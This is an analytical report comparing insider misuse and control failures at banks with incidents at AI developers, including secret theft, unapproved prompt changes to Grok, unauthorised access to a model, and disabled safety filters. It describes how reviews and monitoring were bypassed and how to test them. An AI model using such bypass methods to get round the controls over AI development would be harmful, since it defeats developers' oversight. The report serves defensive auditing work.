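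On 8 January 2008, for example, an employee asked Kerviel about eight trades that had pushed the bank's risk from one trading partner far too high. She later admitted she hadn't understood his explanation. He deleted the trades the next day, and on 10 January staff closed the alert. But the accountants who calculate the bank's capital were using data sent before the deletion. Their figures came out much too high on 15 January, and they kept asking questions. Kerviel then named a different trading partner and forged a confirmation from it. On 18 January a colleague suggested phoning that partner, and the call the next day revealed that the trades didn't exist.

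Staff wouldn't have needed to phone about every alert. If they had independently checked a random tenth of the 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, the chance of checking at least one would have been 1 − 0.9^39, or about 98%. They would probably have made their first check by the seventh alert, in February 2007. At the end of that month his index position was €2.6 billion, about a twentieth of its final size. A check might not have exposed him at once, because many of the early alerts concerned trades that didn't yet name a partner, so staff would have had to insist on a name and then call that partner.

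Kerviel's managers missed other signs. After his direct manager resigned in January 2007, nobody took over for two and a half months, and in March Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main trading account. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times the previous year's, and attributed €25 million of that to trading for the bank's own profit. The inspectors could trace only about €3 million to legitimate trades of that kind. His reluctance to take holidays came up formally four times, and a senior manager accepted his explanations for that too.

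The inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors hadn't known about his hidden bets. Kerviel has always said that they knew and ignored the bets. The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in what they concluded, but French courts convicted him. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's failings.

### UBS and the reports that reached the wrong people

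UBS, a Swiss bank, reviewed its own controls in July 2008 because of the Kerviel case. It found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically over a long period, but suggested looking more closely at its business in exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. Hidden unauthorised trading began that December, according to the UK regulator's *Final Notice* (FSA, 2012). By September 2011 Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the London desk for those funds, had lost $2.3 billion.

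In April 2011 responsibility for the desk moved from a supervisor who sat near the traders to one in the United States. The bank's supervisory software kept sending the report on cancelled, changed and late fund trades to the old supervisor. The equivalent report for futures, which Adoboli used for most of his bets, didn't work at all until 26 August. After that, the software sent it only to the traders on the desk, whom it was meant to check.

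The new supervisor still had other warning signs. The desk broke its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. On one occasion the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit, while reminding them to ask permission first. The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. Some increase was expected after the reorganisation, but the desk's managers didn't ask how it was making so much more money.

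Reconciliation found some of the invented trades. The software let traders enter a deal with another part of UBS without a matching entry on the other side, and one such deal appeared as a mismatch from mid-July until August. A junior employee accepted Adoboli's explanation. Operations staff had come to see their job as helping traders clear mismatches, and some hoped to move to the trading side. In August Adoboli asked finance staff to hold back a total of $1.6 billion of profits and losses from the reported results, and a junior controller didn't challenge him adequately.

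In June 2010, UBS's internal auditors found that supervisors didn't always receive the reports they needed and that compliance staff didn't monitor how supervisors handled irregular alerts. The auditors rated these findings as medium risk, so the findings didn't go to the board's committees. That rating also let the auditors close them on documentary evidence without testing the fixes, and they closed all of them. That December, UBS's risk staff decided against the special review of the fund business because a recent internal audit had covered the desk. In July 2011 the auditors raised a more serious finding about the data behind the alerts, with a deadline of 31 December, but UBS discovered the losses on 14 September.

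The auditors could have entered a test trade and checked whether the right supervisor received the report. A test in 2010 might have found no fault, because the desk didn't change supervisors until April 2011. Auditors therefore need to repeat the test whenever a team changes managers or systems. An AI developer that reorganises its research teams could plant a violation and check whether the report reaches the right supervisor.

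The notice doesn't cover how UBS discovered the losses, but evidence at Adoboli's trial showed that he confessed in an email to an accountant who had been asking about his trades. A jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and he received a seven-year sentence. The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, after a discount for settling early.

### Morgan Stanley's untested access limits

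Galen Marsh, a Morgan Stanley employee, took data on about 730,000 client accounts between 2011 and 2014, according to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Failed to Safeguard Customer Data* (2016). The accounts belonged to about 330,000 households, according to an extract from the SEC's order in NYU Law's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC*.

The data was in two internal web portals that were supposed to show employees only their own clients. The law firm Wiley, in *Morgan Stanley Pays $1 Million in Settlement with SEC* (2016), explains that Marsh guessed branch and group numbers until a portal showed him other people's clients. One kind of report had no access limit. WealthBriefing reports about 4,000 unauthorised searches on one portal between October 2013 and December 2014, roughly nine a day, and 1,900 on the other in 2014.

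Marsh sent the data to a server at his home through his personal website. Morgan Stanley blocked some categories of website, but it didn't block his because the site had no category. Someone else then probably hacked the server, and some of the data appeared online with an offer to sell more. Morgan Stanley found the data on 27 December 2014 during a routine sweep of the internet, according to The National Law Review.

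Morgan Stanley had a written rule against looking up other employees' clients and software meant to enforce it. But the SEC found that nobody had tested the software in at least ten years or monitored how employees used the client-data portals. The bank paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Marsh, the employee who broke the rule, pleaded guilty to a computer crime and was sentenced to three years' probation and ordered to repay $600,000.

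Wiley objects that the SEC seems to expect employers to prevent unauthorised access "with flawless accuracy". That would be unreasonable as a general standard, but this flaw was so simple that a tester who typed in another branch's number would probably have found it the same day.

AI developers have similar gaps. The forum group that reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview also did so by guessing, in this case guessing the model's location. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always tested, according to the story in The Indian Express. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

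### JPMorgan's missing orders

JPMorgan uses software to look for suspicious trading, but the software can check only the orders it receives. In 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, the bank discovered that the software wasn't receiving some orders from several markets. On one US exchange, it had missed billions of order messages since 2014, according to the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2024). JPMorgan said most of these messages came from three firms that used its connection to trade by algorithm. The case involves no known misuse by staff.

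JPMorgan's quarterly reconciliation, meant to find missing data, left out data that came directly from exchanges. Staff assumed that this data came from a "golden source" and didn't need testing. The exchange may well have sent perfect data, but the bank hadn't set up its own systems to take all of it in. The reconciliation skipped these feeds more than twenty times before anyone noticed.

In March 2024 the OCC (2024) fined JPMorgan $250 million for gaps on at least thirty trading venues. The Federal Reserve fined it another $98.2 million, and in May the CFTC fined it $200 million, half of which the earlier payments could offset. With that offset, the fines total about $448 million. JPMorgan admitted to the CFTC how large the gaps were and what caused them, but it neither admitted nor denied the findings in the OCC's *Consent Order*.

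JPMorgan also reviewed the trading orders its software had missed. By February 2024 it had nearly finished and had found no employee misconduct, according to Banking Dive. The OCC ended its order requiring corrective measures in March 2026.

Much the same lapse occurred on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where a setting had switched off the biological-weapons filters and their logging. Staff at both companies had few alerts to read and no way to tell whether the system had found nothing to flag or was disconnected.

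The OCC also ordered JPMorgan to obtain its non-objection before connecting to any new trading venue. An AI developer could similarly bar anyone from using a new internal platform until a marked test request sent through it has appeared in the security team's log. Repeating the test daily would reveal a broken connection to the log within a day.

### Twelve cases side by side

The table compares the four bank cases with eight from AI developers. The delay is the time between the first clear signal and the company's discovery of the problem. The table includes JPMorgan and the OpenAI code repository because controls failed in both cases, although neither involves known misuse.

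| Case | Kind of misuse | First clear signal | What exposed it | Delay | Failed control | Status of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | Hidden bets | Manager spots an unauthorised position, July 2005 | Capital calculation, then a phone call | 30 months | Checking explanations | Proved |
| UBS | Hidden bets | Desk breaks its limit, June 2011 | Accountant's questions, then a confession | 83 days | Supervision, reconciliation | Proved |
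| Morgan Stanley | Theft of client data | Searches of other people's clients, 2011 | Stolen data for sale online | At least 3 years | Access limits | Theft admitted by the employee; control failures found by the SEC |
| JPMorgan | None known | Missing orders, 2014 | Work on connecting a new exchange | About 7 years | Complete surveillance data | Main gaps admitted |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft of secrets | First upload, May 2022 | A later upload, then a search of old logs | 587 days | Transfer monitoring | Proved, under appeal |
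| Xuechen Li, xAI | Theft of secrets | Copying from a laptop, July 2025 | Routine log review | 17 days | Limits on copying | Alleged |
| Grok, February 2025 | Harmful prompt change | The proposed change itself | Users | Unclear | Prompt review | Change admitted; failed review reported |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unapproved prompt change | Live prompt differs from approved one | Users | Under 2 days | Prompt review | Admitted |
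| Microsoft's GPT-4 test | Unapproved deployment | Users see odd behaviour, 2022 | Reports of that behaviour | Unclear | Safety board approval | Missing approval admitted; discovery alleged |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Secret recording | Questions about meetings, August 2026 | Security sweep | 44 days | Control of the room | Alleged |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use outside assignments | Contractors use the wrong models | Outside tip | About 2 weeks | Limits on an API key | Admitted |
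| OpenAI's code repository | None known | Staff warnings before late 2022 | Staff knew already | Unclear | Least privilege | Reported; partly disputed |

Most of the AI cases with known delays were discovered faster than the bank cases, but that may only be because the companies are young. xAI was founded in 2023, so a case there could not yet have gone undiscovered for seven years.

### Which failures recur

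Six explanations for such failures seem plausible before the cases are examined closely. In the next table, a case counts for an explanation if the known facts fit it, and against it if they contradict it. In the remaining cases, the answer is unclear or the question doesn't arise.

| Possible pattern | For | Against | Unclear or not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accept the suspect's word | 3 | 3 | 6 |
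| Access is wider than the job | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Monitoring misses a system or activity | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| People can bypass a review | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Outsiders or chance expose the problem | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Leaders set warnings aside for speed | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Somebody bypassed the check in four of the five cases that had a review or second check that could be bypassed. That is the highest proportion for any of the recurring failures, though five cases is a small sample. Kerviel deleted trades before the other side could confirm them, and Adoboli entered deals that needed no matching entry. Somebody at xAI got around prompt review in May 2025, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board had looked at it. The exception is the February change to Grok, which reportedly went through review without the reviewers catching it.

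Kerviel and Adoboli both used features of their banks' systems that had legitimate purposes. Société Générale's software, for example, accepted trades marked "pending" because traders sometimes had to record a deal before the trading partner's details were in the system. AI developers make similar allowances for emergency access, short experiments and small trials. Auditors looking for ways around a review could start with these allowances and check how many people use each one and how often.

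Gaps in monitoring are the most common failure. At the banks, they include the cancelled trades that Société Générale never checked, UBS's misdirected reports, Morgan Stanley's portals and JPMorgan's missing orders. At the AI developers, xAI's users apparently noticed the May change to Grok before its staff did, Anthropic missed the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had no camera in the conference room where Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder. Exceptions include the February change to Grok, which was in the approved prompt, and the Ding and Li cases, where the companies had logs of the copying.

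This count means less than it seems to, because almost any act that goes unnoticed for a while must have passed through something nobody was monitoring. Nearly any collection of cases would show the same pattern. The more useful finding is that people at UBS, JPMorgan and Anthropic had reason to think the monitoring was working. Auditors can test such a belief by planting violations and checking whether the monitoring catches them.

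People had more access than their jobs required at Morgan Stanley, in the Mythos Preview case, reportedly in OpenAI's repository, and at Société Générale, whose software let Kerviel make correction entries that were normally for trading assistants. Alfozan is a fifth case if prosecutors are right that he entered a room he wasn't authorised to use. But Ding and Adoboli mostly abused access that their jobs required. Excluding the alleged and reported cases leaves three cases of excessive access against these two. Least privilege is still worth having, but it wouldn't have stopped Ding or Adoboli, and Kerviel could have hidden his bets without the correction entries.

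In six of the cases, staff had an alert or a tip about particular people. Staff at Société Générale, UBS and Google accepted the person's explanation, at least for a time. By their own accounts, xAI and OpenAI gathered evidence before confronting Li and Alfozan, and Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes.

The suspect's word was accepted in only half of the cases, but these include both cases with billion-dollar losses and the only AI theft that a court has found proved. Staff should therefore check explanations independently before they close a serious alert, even if no formal investigation has begun. The evidence shouldn't come from the suspect, who may forge it, as Kerviel did with emails.

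Outsiders or chance exposed six of the problems. Users noticed both changes to Grok, someone outside Anthropic tipped it off, criminals put Morgan Stanley's data up for sale, and JPMorgan found its gap while working on something else. In the sixth case, a former OpenAI researcher alleges that the safety board learned of Microsoft's test from reports about Bing. In the Société Générale, UBS, Li and Alfozan cases, by contrast, the company's own staff found the problem by asking the right question or looking in the right place. Ding's case is mixed, because Google noticed one upload itself but found the earlier ones only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference.

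The cases don't support the idea that leaders habitually set warnings aside for speed, so it shouldn't be listed as a recurring failure. Only the case of OpenAI's repository fits, and that account relies on unnamed people. OpenAI also disputes how exposed its most sensitive work was. Société Générale's inspectors partly blamed rapid growth, because trading volumes had doubled in a year and the staff who process trades were short-handed. The FSA likewise found that UBS's operations staff put efficiency before control. But overworked staff missing a warning is a different problem from leaders setting one aside to move faster. Companies rarely record such a choice by leaders, so it may be more common than the public record suggests.

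Both rogue traders also had a change of manager. Kerviel's hidden positions grew enormously after his manager left, and Adoboli's losses were discovered five months after his desk changed supervisors. No AI case in the table clearly shows the same pattern. Two bank cases are weak evidence, but a change of manager is easy to spot, and checking that the new manager receives the right alerts takes little time.

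### Larger studies of insiders

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected insider cases for more than twenty years. In a 2004 study with the US Secret Service, Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues examined 23 incidents at banks and other financial companies. In 87% of them, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. People who weren't responsible for security, including customers, detected 61% of the incidents.

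Those findings fit the cases in the table fairly well. Marsh typed numbers into a web portal. According to the Department of Justice, Ding copied text into the Notes application on his laptop and saved it as PDF files. Neither had to break through technical defences, so software that looks for hacking tools would probably have missed both. But the study covers incidents from 1996 to 2002, and companies' monitoring software has improved a lot since then.

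In 2012, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues published a larger study for CERT of 80 frauds in US financial services, 67 of them by insiders. On average, the frauds were detected 32 months after they began. People who stole slowly did more damage and escaped notice for longer. Audits, customer complaints and suspicious colleagues exposed most of the frauds.

The average of 32 months is longer than the 12-month median in the fraud examiners' survey, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A few very long frauds raise an average but barely affect a median, and the two sources cover different kinds of cases. Both figures still suggest that a developer should plan for misuse that lasts a year or more, which affects how long it should keep logs.

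CERT's researchers have also found that people who steal intellectual property often do so within about a month of leaving. xAI alleges that Li fit this pattern, copying files three days before he resigned, but Ding made his first uploads nineteen months before he left. Checking people who resign should catch a good share of thefts, though not ones like Ding's.

None of these studies is about AI developers, whose customers would be less likely to notice a theft.

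### Why detected cases can't show how often controls fail

The table and the CERT studies include only cases that somebody detected. Suppose staff at several AI developers commit 100 thefts. In 50 of them, the thief copies a lot of data in one night, and in the other 50, the thief takes a few files a week. If the companies detect 80% of the fast thefts and 10% of the slow ones, they will find 40 fast thefts and 5 slow ones. Anyone who studied those 45 cases would conclude that nearly 90% of thefts are fast, when only half are.

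Published averages for detection delays have a similar bias. They leave out thefts that haven't been detected yet, including any that began years ago, so the real delays are probably longer.

A detected case also has to become public. Banks often have to tell a regulator, and regulators publish their penalties. An AI developer that catches an employee browsing another team's folder can usually keep the matter private. The public is more likely to hear about misuse that outsiders found, as with Grok, or that ended in court, as with Ding and Li. This probably makes discovery by outsiders look more common than it is. The bank cases were chosen because investigators documented them unusually well, so the twelve cases aren't a random sample even of the public ones.

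The cases also can't show that a weakness causes misuse. In five of the twelve, someone had more access than their job required. If half of all companies without an incident give staff equally wide access, then wide access doesn't distinguish the companies that had one. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to examine the controls at companies with no known incident.

Hindsight also makes the failures look worse. Société Générale's inspectors already knew Kerviel was guilty when they searched for alerts about him. The report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that honest traders set off in the same period. It was probably large, because the staff who monitored market risk blamed many of Kerviel's alerts on recurring problems with recording trades. His colleagues saw the thirty-nine alerts one at a time, spread across several departments and mixed with false alarms, so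 the alerts looked less damning then than they do in a list.

Société Générale partly reduced the selection problem after it discovered Kerviel's fraud. Its inspectors searched the rest of the bank's trading business for his techniques, such as entering and then cancelling trades with late start dates, and for warning signs such as untaken holidays. They found no other fraud of the same kind. Such a search can't find someone who used a different method, but it covers traders whom nobody suspected. An AI developer could do the same after any confirmed case, for example by checking every employee's uploads for PDF files made the way Ding made his.
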